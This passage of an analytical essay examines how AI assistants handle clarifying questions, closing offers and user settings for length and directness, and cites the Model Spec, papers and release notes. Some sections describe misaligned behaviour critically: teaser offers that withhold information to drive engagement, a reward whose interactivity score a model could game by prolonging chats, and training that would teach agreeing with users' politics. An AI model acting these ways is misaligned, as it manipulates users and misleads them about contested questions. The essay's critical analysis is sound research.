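Under the same version of the Spec, the assistant was to decide whether to ask a question by weighing the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking. Before asking the user, it was to look for the missing information in the conversation or in outside sources. It was normally to attempt an answer and mention what further information would improve it, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task was too unclear. If a question was trivial, OpenAI preferred the assistant to state an assumption that the user could correct.

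This comparison can be written as a rule. Let p be the chance that the assistant's best guess is right, L the cost to the user of a wrong guess, and c the cost of answering a question. Asking is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × L > c

If a wrong guess wastes ten minutes and a question takes one, the assistant should ask whenever it has more than a 10% chance of guessing wrong. But if the user can correct a wrong guess in one minute, by replying "She wears gold", asking first never saves time, because every user has to spend a minute answering and only some would have had to correct a guess.

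The Spec's examples mostly fit the rule. When a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the assistant should ask for the name, since a wrong guess could be dangerous. When someone wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, it should ask about the tone and any shared memories, because a generic card is hardly any use. A request for popular colleges in Rochester should get a list for Rochester, New York, ending with an invitation to say if the user meant a different Rochester. OpenAI counted asking "Do you mean Rochester, New York, or Rochester, Minnesota?" instead as a mistake.

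But for "Who's on the roster of the giants?", which could refer to teams in San Francisco, New York or Japan, it approved of asking and rejected an unsupported guess. These two cases differ only slightly. Perhaps Rochester, New York, is a safer guess than any one of the three teams.

The assistant could also skip the question about the Giants if it remembered that the user was a San Francisco fan. Newsroom America reports that when OpenAI reorganized the Spec in October 2026, it added a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

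OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which announces a new default model for ChatGPT, compares the older and newer models' answers to a question of taste. A user asks which new tea place to try. The older model lists well-known places in San Francisco. The newer one infers from past chats that the user often visits a particular tea house and prefers Taiwanese tea to sugary drinks, and recommends places to match. Users can see which memories the model used and correct them, although the list they see may be incomplete.

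Memory can likewise replace a clarifying question about necklaces, which saves the buyer a message. On the tax question, using memory has the same drawback as asking, except that the user may not notice. A user who is asked about their politics at least knows that the assistant is taking their politics into account.

### Offers that add detail and offers that replace an answer

One of the model replies in the 2025 Spec answers the question "Is it better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder?" It has a paragraph on each option. Adoption can save a life and often costs less, but the dog's history may be uncertain. A breeder offers known traits and a health history, usually at a higher price. The reply then suggests adoption for people who want to give a home to a dog in need and a breeder for those with specific needs, such as a hypoallergenic dog. It offers more after giving this advice,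 ending with "Would you like more information on either?"

This offer only adds detail, so readers who ignore it have still seen both views and know which circumstances favor each. The Spec's model reply about taxing the wealthy also gives both sides, but it ends without an offer.

OpenAI also approved of two replies to "Do you believe in affirmative action?" One gives the main argument on each side and then asks for the user's opinion. In the other, the assistant says it has no opinion, mentions that it can present several perspectives, and asks why the user wants to know. The second reply has a coverage of zero unless the user writes back. There seems to be little reason for an assistant to offer the perspectives when it could give them in two sentences.

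Asking for the user's opinion can also do harm. In the study that compared models' replies with views from crowd discussions, models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief. A user who is asked "What's your take on it?" may reveal one, and the next reply may then cover fewer views than the first. That doesn't matter much if the first reply has already covered the main views, as it has here.

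### Why ratings of a single reply undervalue both designs

Raters usually see the conversation so far and compare candidates for the next message, so they can't see how much a clarifying question would improve the answer that follows it. They tend to choose a complete answer, which may answer the wrong question. For "What is the largest US state?", "Alaska" looks complete, whereas "By area or by population?" doesn't contain an answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models so often assume one reading of an ambiguous request. LLM judges have also marked down clarifying questions.

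Offers have a similar problem. A rater who reads "Silver, because it costs less. Would you like the case for gold?" can't see the case for gold or know whether the buyer would have accepted the offer. The rating therefore can't show whether the offer leads to a useful second message or to padding.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a project at Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech, makes the same complaint that a conversation can go badly even when every message in it is rated highly. A model might write a fine introduction to an article and later a fine conclusion, but the two may not fit together. It might have done better to ask whether the conclusion should have the same tone as the introduction. Both papers therefore judge a message by what happens after it.

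### Training on the next turn

Zhang, Knox and Choi used a test set of 1,960 short factual questions that people had typed into Google. Annotators had found 1,172 of them ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each, so ambiguity is common even in questions that look simple. The models were small and are now old, dating from 2023 and 2024.

The researchers first trained the small models on examples of clarifying questions. To make each example, they gave GPT-4 a search question with its possible answers and had it write a question that would show which answer the person wanted. They made two sets of 4,400 examples, one using answers that people had identified and the other using answers that a model had guessed. They then collected preferences that took the next turn of the conversation into account.

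For each search question, the method creates one simulated user per possible answer. Each user "wants" a different one. The model proposes several first messages, some of them direct answers and others clarifying questions. If the message is a question, every simulated user responds to it and the model then gives each of them an answer. The score of a first message is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted:

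score = users who get their answer / all simulated users

The table shows how this would work for the largest US state, with one user who means area and one who means population.

| First message | User who means area | User who means population | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alaska." | Gets the right answer | Gets the wrong answer | 0.5 |
| "By area or by population?" | Says "area" and gets "Alaska" | Says "population" and gets "California" | 1 |
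| "Do you want that in miles or kilometers?" | Can't explain what they meant | Can't explain what they meant | 0 |

The clarifying question about area or population wins, so training makes the model more likely to write it. The question about miles loses even to a guess, so the method doesn't reward a response just for being a question. When a direct answer and a question score the same, the direct answer wins. For the capital of France, both would score 1, so the model would learn just to say "Paris".

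The rule for ties also matters when the model can't use the user's reply. Suppose the user says "population" and the model still gets the answer wrong. The clarifying question then scores only 0.5, the same as "Alaska", so the rule picks "Alaska". Zhang, Knox and Choi therefore teach a model to ask only when asking would lead to better answers.

To test the trained models, the researchers had GPT-4 play the users. GPT-4 could decline to respond if the clarifying question didn't address the ambiguity, and the model being tested then got no credit for that user. The researchers also threw out responses that gave away the wanted answer, such as "I mean California", because the model could simply repeat it.

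Training that looked one turn ahead did about 5% better at matching the models' answers to the ones users wanted than training on preferences for single replies. It also made the models 3% more accurate at judging when to ask. Both gains are modest, but the second shows that training can teach a model to ask selectively.

The direct answers in this experiment gave one answer each, so it did not test a combined reply such as "Alaska by area, California by population", which satisfies both users in a single message. With two readings, that reply would probably have been best. The method's case for asking first is stronger when there are many readings, or when each one needs a long answer.

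The method would be a bad fit for the tax question. Suppose a developer creates one simulated user who wants to hear "yes" and another who wants to hear "no". If the assistant first asked "Do you favor higher taxes on the wealthy?", it would score 1, because it could then tell each user what they wanted to hear. A reply with both sides would match neither "yes" nor "no" exactly. Training would teach the assistant to find out people's politics and agree with them. The simulation works for ambiguous questions because each user has a right answer that the assistant doesn't know, but a question of value has no such answer.

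### Looking several turns ahead

Wu and colleagues extended the idea to longer tasks. They take a conversation and a candidate for the next message, then let a simulated user and the model continue for up to a few turns. Another language model plays the user. It has a goal, such as producing a particular article, and it behaves like someone who hasn't fully explained what they need. A score for the whole conversation has three parts:

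conversation reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the final product with a reference, such as the original article or the right answer to a mathematics problem. The second part is a penalty of up to 1 that grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write. An LLM judge scores interactivity from 0 to 1. The reward for the candidate message is the average over the simulated continuations, so a clarifying question can receive a high reward if it leads to a better article or a shorter conversation.

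They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way and tested it on three tasks. The table compares it with the same model before training and with a version instructed to ask questions. The writing scores measure similarity to the original article, and the code and mathematics scores are percentages of problems solved.

| | Before training | Told to ask questions | Trained to look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
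| Writing: similarity | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Code: solved | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Code: interactivity | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Mathematics: solved | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Mathematics: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |

The trained model also had shorter conversations than the other two versions. Telling the model to ask questions helped somewhat, but it then sometimes asked unnecessarily. On the writing task, training with simulated future turns also beat training on the same kinds of reward without them, which is the best evidence that the simulated turns caused the improvement.

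The training rewarded interactivity directly, so the large gains in interactivity are less impressive than they look. The results with real people are more convincing. In a study with 201 online workers who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%, so good questions evidently saved more time than they took.

All these tasks depend on information that the user has, as choosing the birthday present does, so the method should suit contested questions of that kind. A developer could simulate shoppers with different budgets and different sisters to buy for, and check whether each ends up with a suitable present. For the tax question, the developer would have to measure the coverage of the whole conversation instead of task success, and shouldn't give the simulated user a preferred answer.

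The interactivity score could also reward needless exchanges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra exchange adds 100 tokens, that λ is 0.0005, and that the judge gives the longer conversation 0.1 more for interactivity. The length penalty lowers the reward by 0.05 and the interactivity score raises it by 0.1, so the model gains by prolonging the conversation even if the user learns nothing. Once the length penalty has reached its maximum, further exchanges add no penalty. A developer who wants clarifying questions only where they help should leave out the interactivity score and reward the questions through task success.

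### How many users have to accept an offer

An offer adds to coverage only if the user accepts it. Let c₁ be the coverage of the first reply, c₂ the coverage after the second, and t the take-up, or the share of users who accept:

expected coverage = c₁ + t × (c₂ − c₁)

Suppose that the first reply to the tax question gives one of four reasonable perspectives and the offer would supply the other three. If 10% of users accept, the expected coverage is 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.325. A brief summary that gives three of the four has a coverage of 0.75 for everyone. To match it, the offer needs a take-up of

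t = (0.75 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.67

so two in three users would have to accept. If each further message supplied only one more perspective, about 81% would have to accept every time.

| Take-up | One view, then an offer of the other three | Three views, then an offer of the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.775 |
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 67% | 0.75 | 0.92 |

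The views also reach people unevenly, which the average of 0.325 doesn't show. Out of 100 users, 10 read all four views and 90 read one. Those 10 were probably already curious about the other views. People who feel sure of their answer have less reason to accept the offer, so it may miss those who would learn most from it.

Take-up also can't exceed the share of people who see the offer. If only 60% of users reach the end of a long reply, an offer placed there can't get 67% take-up even if they all accept. The median reader of Google's AI answers scrolled through less than a third of the text, so this limit matters for long replies. It matters less when the offer follows a single sentence.

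The main argument for an offer is that it spares the 90% of users who don't accept it some reading, but this saves little when a good summary is already short. If the first reply has 20 words, the rest has 60 and the summary has 45, an offer with 10% take-up means that users read 26 words on average. They save 19 words, perhaps five seconds, and their expected coverage falls by more than half. An offer makes more sense for 500 words of evidence on how tax rates affect investment, which few people want and nobody can put into one line. The dog-adoption reply uses its offer this way, for detail about views it has already given.

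Take-up also matters for training, because a language model playing the user may accept offers far more often than real people do. If simulated users accept 90% of offers, the one-view reply has an expected coverage of 0.925, which is higher than the summary's, so training would favor it. If real users then accept only 10%, its expected coverage is 0.325. A developer should therefore measure take-up among real users first and make the simulated users accept at the same rate.

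Changing the interface could raise take-up. In October 2026, OpenAI began testing a feature in its coding tool Codex that suggests the user's next message. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the suggestion appears in the message box, where the user can press Tab to accept it and then edit it before sending. If a chat assistant suggested "What's the case for gold?", the buyer would hardly have to type. According to the same notes, GPT-6, which came to ChatGPT that month, can begin answering while it is still working and add more findings without another prompt. An assistant could use this to give a direct answer at once and the main alternatives a few seconds later, so the user wouldn't have to ask for them.

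### Offers that serve engagement

A company that wants people to keep chatting has another reason to end replies with offers. One easy way to get someone to write again is to withhold information, as in "There's one thing about gold that most buyers overlook. Want to hear it?" If the point is worth knowing, the assistant should have included it in the answer.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March 16, 2026 announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced endings like this in ChatGPT. The notes called them "teaser-style phrasing" and gave examples including "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The news aggregator Particle.news reported that Reddit users had called the endings annoying and designed for engagement, and that some said they had stopped using ChatGPT. Complaints on a forum don't show how most users felt, but they suggest that bad offers can drive some people away.

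On May 5, GPT-5.5 Instant replaced that model as the default. OpenAI said it "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions" but gave no figure. In TechRadar's *OpenAI finally fixed the most annoying thing about ChatGPT*, a reviewer noticed the difference and preferred the new style. OpenAI's announcement doesn't separate clarifying questions from closing offers, and it has no data on how often users accepted the previous model's offers.

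Neither model is the default now. OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on October 14, and on October 29 it made GPT-6's replies more concise and less flattering for free users, Go users and signed-out users, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers didn't change.

Removing offers can also reduce coverage. If a model gives one of four views and 10% of users accept its offer of the rest, removing the offer lowers expected coverage from 0.325 to 0.25. That loss is small, and a developer can easily avoid it by moving the other views into the reply before removing the offer. The word "unnecessary" in OpenAI's announcement is therefore important. The wording of an offer largely determines what people lose by ignoring it.

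| Closing line after "Silver, because it costs less." | What a reader who ignores it learns |
|---|---|
| "There's one thing most buyers overlook. Want to hear it?" | Nothing |
| "Would you like more information?" | Nothing |
| "Would you like the case for gold?" | That there is a case for gold |
| "Gold doesn't tarnish, though. Shall I compare prices?" | The main reason to choose gold |

The third line doesn't count towards coverage, but it identifies another reasonable answer, which the buyer can then think about without the assistant's help. The fourth line already contains the brief summary, and it offers something that does need another message.

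### Measuring conversations instead of replies

Take-up is the easiest of these to measure, but a developer shouldn't use it as the goal. Suppose one assistant gives three of the four views on taxes and offers the last, and 5% of users accept. Another gives one view and a teaser, and 40% accept and read the rest. The second has eight times the take-up, but average coverage after two turns, across everyone who asked, is 0.76 for the first and 0.55 for the second. A model trained to maximize take-up would learn to leave more out of its first reply.

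The average has to include people who never wrote back. This matters especially for clarifying questions, since someone who leaves after "Does she usually wear gold or silver?" leaves without an answer. Suppose a plain guess of "silver" suits 70% of buyers, and asking leads to the right metal for everyone who replies. Asking is better if fewer than 30% of buyers leave without replying. If 35% leave, only 65% get a suitable recommendation, fewer than with the guess. Answering "Silver, unless she usually wears gold" avoids this risk.

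Abandoned conversations are harder to interpret after a direct answer. A buyer who reads "silver" and closes the app may be annoyed or satisfied. The developer should count people who leave before getting any answer separately from those who leave afterwards. It would also help to randomly give users a brief summary, an answer with an offer of more, or a clarifying question, and to ask a sample of them the next day whether they got what they needed.

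An LLM judge can list the main perspectives that a first reply leaves out and check whether the closing offer names any of them. If the reply left out gold, "Would you like the case for gold?" would pass and "Want to know more?" would fail. Developers could report the share of offers that pass alongside take-up, which would make it easy to spot when teasers are raising take-up.

Clarifying questions need a different check, which doesn't require users. A developer answers the assistant's question in two opposite ways and compares the replies. For the necklace, "She wears gold" and "She wears silver" should lead to different recommendations. If they don't, the assistant had no reason to ask. For the tax question, "I think the rich should pay more" and "I think they pay enough" should lead to replies that still state the same main views.

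## Letting users set length and directness

An assistant can let users choose the length of its replies in advance, so that it doesn't have to guess or ask each time. Someone tired of 356-word replies about necklaces could choose short ones once and get them from then on. This respects the user's wishes as long as the shorter replies don't also become one-sided.

### Length, firmness and number of views

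A reply's length, the firmness of its wording and the number of views it states can each change separately. The table starts with a short reply and changes one of these at a time.

| Change | Reply | Words | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Silver, because it costs less. Gold doesn't tarnish, though." | 9 | 2 |
| Longer | "Silver, because it costs less and leaves more of the budget for a card or flowers. Gold doesn't tarnish, though, so it needs less cleaning." | 25 | 2 |
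| Less firm | "Perhaps silver, because it costs less. Gold doesn't tarnish, though." | 10 | 2 |
| Fewer views | "Silver, because it costs less and suits most outfits." | 9 | 1 |

The last reply is exactly as long as the first and no firmer, though it seems concise and confident. It replaces the mention of gold with a second reason to buy silver. A control labeled "direct" could easily produce this reply, because people use the word both for replies that come to the point and for replies that don't mention alternatives.

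Even a control for tone can change what a reply contains. ChatGPT has a warmth setting, and OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that choosing less warmth should not change a reply's length or completeness. It gives two sample replies about preparing for a job interview, both 26 words long. The warm one uses ten words for encouragement and gives three pieces of advice. The neutral one gives five, adding advice to research the company and check the logistics. These are only illustrations, but they show that at a fixed length, more encouragement leaves less room for advice.

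### The controls in late 2026

Developers who build on OpenAI's models can set the length of replies fairly directly. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes a setting called text.verbosity, which sets the default level of detail to low, medium or high. The guide also advises developers to specify what a short answer must keep. Its sample instruction tells the model to keep facts, decisions and caveats, and to cut introductions, repetition and optional background first. A developer could add "the main opposing answer" to the items to keep, since a caveat about one answer isn't a second answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the guide to the newer models, warns that GPT-6 Astra tends to write detailed, heavily formatted replies. It suggests prompts for changing the style and doesn't mention text.verbosity.

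The setting may be little more than a line of text in the model's instructions. In *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the system converts low, medium and high to 1, 2 and 5 on a ten-point scale and adds the number to those instructions. This is one user's account of an older model. If it is right, low and medium were only one point apart, which might explain the thread's original complaint that low had no effect.

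People who use ChatGPT itself choose among personalities. Efficient, the closest to a length setting, gives a direct answer first and then concise reasoning. OpenAI says a personality "only guides how ChatGPT communicates", but according to its own descriptions, the content differs too. Friendly replies bring up trade-offs and help users make their own decisions, and Candid replies point out risks and gaps. The description of Efficient mentions none of this, so someone who picks it for the plain tone may also get fewer viewpoints.

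In the sample replies on the same page, however, the shorter style sometimes gives more options or a less direct answer. Asked how to spend a rainy day, Efficient lists eight activities in 17 words, with no reason to choose any of them. Friendly suggests six in 83 words, sorted by whether the user wants comfort or wants to get something done. Another user, whose message has gone unanswered for an hour, asks, "Am I overthinking this?" Friendly begins with "Probably." Efficient replies that an hour isn't unusual and doesn't imply anything, but never says yes or no.

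Users can also write their own rules. ChatGPT has custom instructions, and Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes a similar box for instructions that apply to a whole account. Mistral AI's *Set custom instructions* describes a box like this alongside a choice of tone. Anthropic says its coding tool, Claude Code, has a Concise style that leads with the result and skips the preamble. Custom instructions can be as precise as the user likes, for example "Keep it under 50 words, but always tell me the main opposing view." Few people are likely to write that, because they would first have to suspect that a short reply might omit the opposing view.

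Several controls can apply at once. OpenAI notes that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious replies, may override the personality a user has chosen. The assistant can also infer preferences the user never stated. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec let a user's history override style guidelines, so an assistant could start writing shorter replies because the user had seemed impatient before.

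### How commanding prompts change replies

Users also influence length and directness by how they word a question. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026) measured the effect of wording on hedging with 100 questions and three small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, which is now old. Half the questions had factual answers, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and half were matters of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work. Each model answered every question in three versions: the plain question, the question with a friendly invitation to include caveats, and the question with "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini then scored the hedging in all 900 replies from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

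| Average hedging score | Invited to add caveats | Plain question | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion questions | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Factual questions | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The drop from 2.38 to 0.43 exaggerates the effect of a demand, because the first version asked for caveats. The plain question is a fairer baseline, and the drop from 1.59 to 0.43 is still large. The paper attributes this drop to commanding language and says its prompts avoid explicit instructions against hedging, but "No maybes, no qualifiers" is such an instruction. The experiment therefore mainly shows that models follow instructions. Testing tone alone would require an equally blunt prompt that doesn't forbid hedging, such as "Tell me now: is remote work better than office work?"

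The scores are also somewhat rough. Each model answered each version only once, and GPT-4o-mini graded its own replies along with the others. A person who scored 100 of the replies matched GPT-4o-mini's score on 67 and came within one point on 92.

More importantly, nobody counted how many views each reply included. One example suggests that views may disappear along with the hedges. When the question was which programming language is best for beginners, the reply to the friendly version recommended Python and also mentioned JavaScript, while the reply to the demand named only Python. A reply could easily have dropped "often" and "depends" and kept JavaScript, so it would be worth scoring the 900 replies again for the number of views they include.

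Asked whether it is ethical to eat meat, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No", then added that it had removed the qualifiers because the user wanted none, and that doing so was misleading. The judge gave this reply a 3 for hedging. The user at least learns from it that the question is open, though "No, but many ethicists disagree" would have conveyed that in five words.

### Demands for only "Yes" or "No"

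In an example from the October 2025 Model Spec, a user makes an even stricter demand, asking for only "Yes" or "No" on whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. OpenAI approved of "Yes" and rejected both "No" and a reply that called the question complex. However, it used this example to illustrate questions without moral ambiguity. The example shows that a model shouldn't use complexity as an excuse, but it doesn't cover what the model should do when someone demands a yes or no on a contested subject such as taxes.

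In a closer example from the Spec, a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, "otherwise I will get punished". In the approved reply, the assistant pretends to flip a coin, which lands on "YES". The coin flip makes clear that the choice is arbitrary, which a bare "Yes" would not. But the reply gives no reason for either side, and would be a poor answer for someone who wanted to know which side had the better case.

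A one-word answer is more likely to mislead a user who doesn't know that the question is disputed. Someone who asks whether to tax the wealthy more, yes or no, knows that both answers exist and has probably heard people argue about it. Someone who asks when people first reached the Americas, and wants only a number, may not know that archaeologists disagree. "14,000 years ago" would suggest to them that the date is settled, but "At least 14,000 years ago" wouldn't. Adding a short qualifier is therefore most useful on questions that few people know are disputed.

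It seems reasonable to give users a one-word answer when they specifically ask for one on a particular question. The main drawback is that a model that always picks the same side will give that side to everyone who asks this way. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a general setting for length or directness, because the user chose it before the question came up.

### Training a model to follow a setting

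A developer could train one model to follow every setting by writing the setting into the prompt. For each training question, the developer picks a setting at random and adds a line such as "Length: low". The model writes several replies, and each reply's reward depends on how well it meets that setting. Because the same question comes up under different settings, the model can learn what the line should change in a reply and what should stay the same.

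The reward also has to ensure that every reply says, at least briefly, that the question is contested. The obvious method, a bonus for replies that mention the disagreement, can fail at the shortest setting. Suppose a reply earns 1 point for staying within the limit, loses 0.05 for each word over it, and earns a bonus of 0.3 if it gives the other side. The limit is 10 words at the low setting and 40 at medium. In the last column, a strict requirement replaces the bonus, so a reply without the other side earns nothing.

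| Reply to the tax question | Words | Low, bonus | Medium, bonus | Low, requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, because the wealthy can best afford it." | 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "People disagree. Supporters say the wealthy can best afford to pay, while opponents say higher taxes discourage investment." | 18 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| "Supporters cite ability to pay, while opponents cite investment." | 9 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

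With the bonus, the result depends on whether the model ever writes the nine-word reply. If it doesn't, training favors the one-sided reply at the low setting and the 18-word reply at medium, so the length setting also determines whether users see the other side. With the requirement, training favors the 18-word reply over the one-sided one even at the low setting, and still rewards the model for shortening it.

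If "Opinions vary" is enough to satisfy the requirement, the model will probably add that phrase to every reply, so the judge should check that each reply names the other answer. As with the answer-first format, the training questions must also include ones with settled answers, or the model may learn to add "though some disagree" to facts such as the shape of the earth.

### Reward models fitted to each user

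A more ambitious approach is to learn what each user likes instead of asking. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on pooled ratings serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct replies and 40% like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct, which doesn't suit the 40%. Optimization makes this worse. If the model starts out equally likely to give either kind of reply and τ is 0.1, a 60/40 split among raters leads it to reply directly 98% of the time.

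Gârbacea concludes that personalization would help people in the minority without making anyone else worse off. This is plausible for style, since one person's formal replies don't affect another person's casual ones, and nobody has to keep writing the same instructions. The paper also cites gains of 15–30% for personalized models on LaMP, a personalization benchmark, but these gains don't show how personalization affects the views in a reply.

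A serious objection to training on one person's ratings is that, on contested questions, it rewards agreement with that person. Suppose a user who favors higher taxes repeatedly chooses a short reply arguing for them over a long reply that gives both sides. The user may have wanted brevity or agreement, and a reward model fitted to these choices will probably reward both to some extent. A length setting avoids this problem because it contains no information about the user's politics. Based on PARETO's ratings, a fully personal reward would favor the argument for each user's own side.

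Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of manipulation, of locking in a person's present values, and of filter bubbles, in which people see only views like their own. To address these, Gârbacea proposes bounded personalization, which keeps universal safety constraints and lets the rest vary. A developer could make the minimum statement of disagreement one of those constraints. The personal part of the reward would then influence tone and length, but no user's ratings could train the model to leave out the other side.

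So far, personal reward models have struggled to learn even harmless preferences. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split the reward into a part that all users share and a part for each user. In simplified notation,

reward for user u = e · (s + d_u)

Here e is a list of numbers that an existing reward model computes for a prompt and reply, s is a list of weights that all users share, and d_u lists how much user u's weights differ from s. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If d_u is zero for every user, the formula becomes an ordinary reward model, so comparing the two versions shows how much d_u contributes.

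The personal part of the model made no detectable contribution. The researchers used data from 200 people in Community Alignment, a large preference dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The model predicted about 67% of new choices correctly, and removing the personal part changed this by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users, learning from only five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights alone. The PRISM data, which has far fewer comparisons per person, showed no reliable benefit either, consistent with the tiny gain Chen and colleagues found there.

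The method can find differences when they are strong. In an artificial population whose members often wanted opposite things, a user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared set predicted only 52%. Eldagla and colleagues caution that real preferences may be weaker or take a form their method can't detect. But if 225 comparisons don't reveal what a person likes, it makes sense to let the person choose it from a menu.

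There is a little direct evidence that people like different styles. Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, first analyzed existing ratings. Raters were more likely to prefer replies richer in information in two datasets, but richness wasn't a significant feature in MultiPref. The researchers then had ten people in the UK, aged 20 to 30, adjust nine features of a reply's style until they liked it best. More extraverted people tended to prefer replies with less information, and people more open to experience tended to prefer a more authoritative style.

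The researchers call this study preliminary. It has 162 usable choices, but any conclusion about extraverts depends on the few extraverts among ten people. The nine features didn't include the number of views, so even a larger study of this kind wouldn't show that some people want only one view.

### What a user agrees to by choosing brevity

The best argument for following a length setting exactly is that the user chose it. Adults can decide how much to read, and an assistant that keeps adding the other side for their own good is being paternalistic. If they want more, they can ask. OpenAI gives a similar reason for making most of its style rules easy to override.

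The argument's weak point is its assumption that someone who chooses fewer words has also chosen fewer views. A person might pick the short setting after getting a page of introduction to a pancake recipe. Weeks later, the setting still applies when they ask how to vote on a tax measure. They wanted to skip long introductions, but nobody told them that short answers might also omit the case against the measure. By contrast, a user who writes "Give me only the case for higher taxes" knows what the reply will leave out.

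A developer could test whether people who choose the short setting also want only one view. These users would see two replies of about nine words, one giving a single view and the other giving two, and say which they prefer. For half of them, the single view would be one they agree with, and for the other half one they don't, so that agreement doesn't decide the result. If most prefer the reply with two views, they chose the setting only for brevity. If many prefer the single view, the developer could offer "one answer only" as a separate option, with a label that explains what it leaves out.

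The October 2025 Model Spec largely supports this separation, because hints and habits can override its style guidelines but not its default of objectivity. OpenAI also stated that customization and personalization in its own consumer products should never override anything stronger than a guideline. A personality or a remembered preference for short replies could therefore shorten the tax reply, but shouldn't remove one side. Read literally, this rule would also stop users from asking for only one side in their custom instructions, although another passage allows them to customize the viewpoint.

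The Spec also limits customization by third parties, such as a company that builds its own version of ChatGPT. Where people expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT itself, the model must not let such customization introduce biases or omissions that could undermine "users' ability to form informed opinions". Developers have much more freedom outside OpenAI's own products. In one approved example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user who asks about the subject gets a plain "No" with arguments for that side. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. The argument from autonomy doesn't apply here because the user hasn't chosen brevity or one-sidedness.

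### Why the default matters more than the menu

Many users may never open these menus. OpenAI's help pages on personalities and characteristics explain how to change these settings but don't give the number of people who do. That number determines which mistakes affect the most people.

Suppose that 5% of users choose the short setting and the rest keep the default, and that replies to contested questions mention the disagreement 95% of the time by default and 60% of the time on the short setting. The overall rate is then about 93%, so a developer who looks only at the average would hardly notice the problem with short replies. If short replies stopped mentioning disagreement altogether, the overall rate would fall by 3 points, which is less than the 4.75 points it would lose if an update lowered the default rate from 95% to 90%.

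Companies change their defaults often. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", and in May it made GPT-5.5 Instant's replies less likely to be too long. These changes affect even people who have never chosen a setting. Most of them probably like seeing fewer caveats, but a caveat like "unless she usually wears gold" contains the second answer, and users who never see that answer won't know it was left out.

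Users who did make a choice can also end up back at the default. Anthropic is turning Claude's styles into skills, which are instructions that users switch on separately. *Styles are moving to skills* explains that the Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets will disappear, and that styles users wrote themselves will become skills that start out disabled. Users who don't read the notice may start getting longer replies. The safest default on contested questions is therefore a brief answer that gives the main views, so that users get one without changing a setting.

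### Testing every setting

To find out what a setting changes, a developer can ask the same contested questions at every setting and record each reply's word count, its coverage, and whether it tells the reader that informed people disagree. The reply "Yes, though many disagree," for example, discloses the disagreement but has zero coverage because it gives no reasons.

A simple graph can show the results by plotting coverage and the share of replies that disclose disagreement against the average number of words per reply. Coverage will probably fall somewhat as replies get shorter, but disclosure should stay nearly level because it takes only a few words. The table gives invented results for two models.

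| Setting | Words | Coverage, both models | Disclosure, model A | Disclosure, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 180 | 0.85 | 98% | 98% |
| Medium | 70 | 0.75 | 97% | 90% |
| Low | 20 | 0.50 | 95% | 55% |

The two models look the same in length and coverage, but on the low setting, nearly half of model B's replies present one answer as if it were the only one, while nearly all of model A's warn the reader that there are others. A developer who measured only coverage would miss this difference.

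The test also needs settled questions, on which disclosure should be close to zero at every setting. It should record which side each reply takes, if any. If the same model answers "yes" to higher taxes in one personality and "no" in another, the personality menu is changing the substance of its answers as well as their style.

Testing every combination of settings would be expensive. ChatGPT has seven personalities, counting the default, and four characteristics with three levels each, which allow 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations. With 50 questions and ten replies to each, testing them all would take 283,500 replies. Changing one control at a time would take only 15 versions and 7,500 replies. The developer could then add the combinations most likely to cause problems, such as the Efficient personality together with a custom instruction to be brief and a demand for a straight answer.

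The developer should repeat the test after every update, because a setting's effect can change while its name stays the same. In early 2026, OpenAI found that it had unintentionally lowered GPT-5.2's Extended thinking time, and restored it on February 4. That setting controls how long the model works before it replies, but a length setting could change in the same way. Users who had chosen "short" would then have no way of knowing that their replies now left out the other side.
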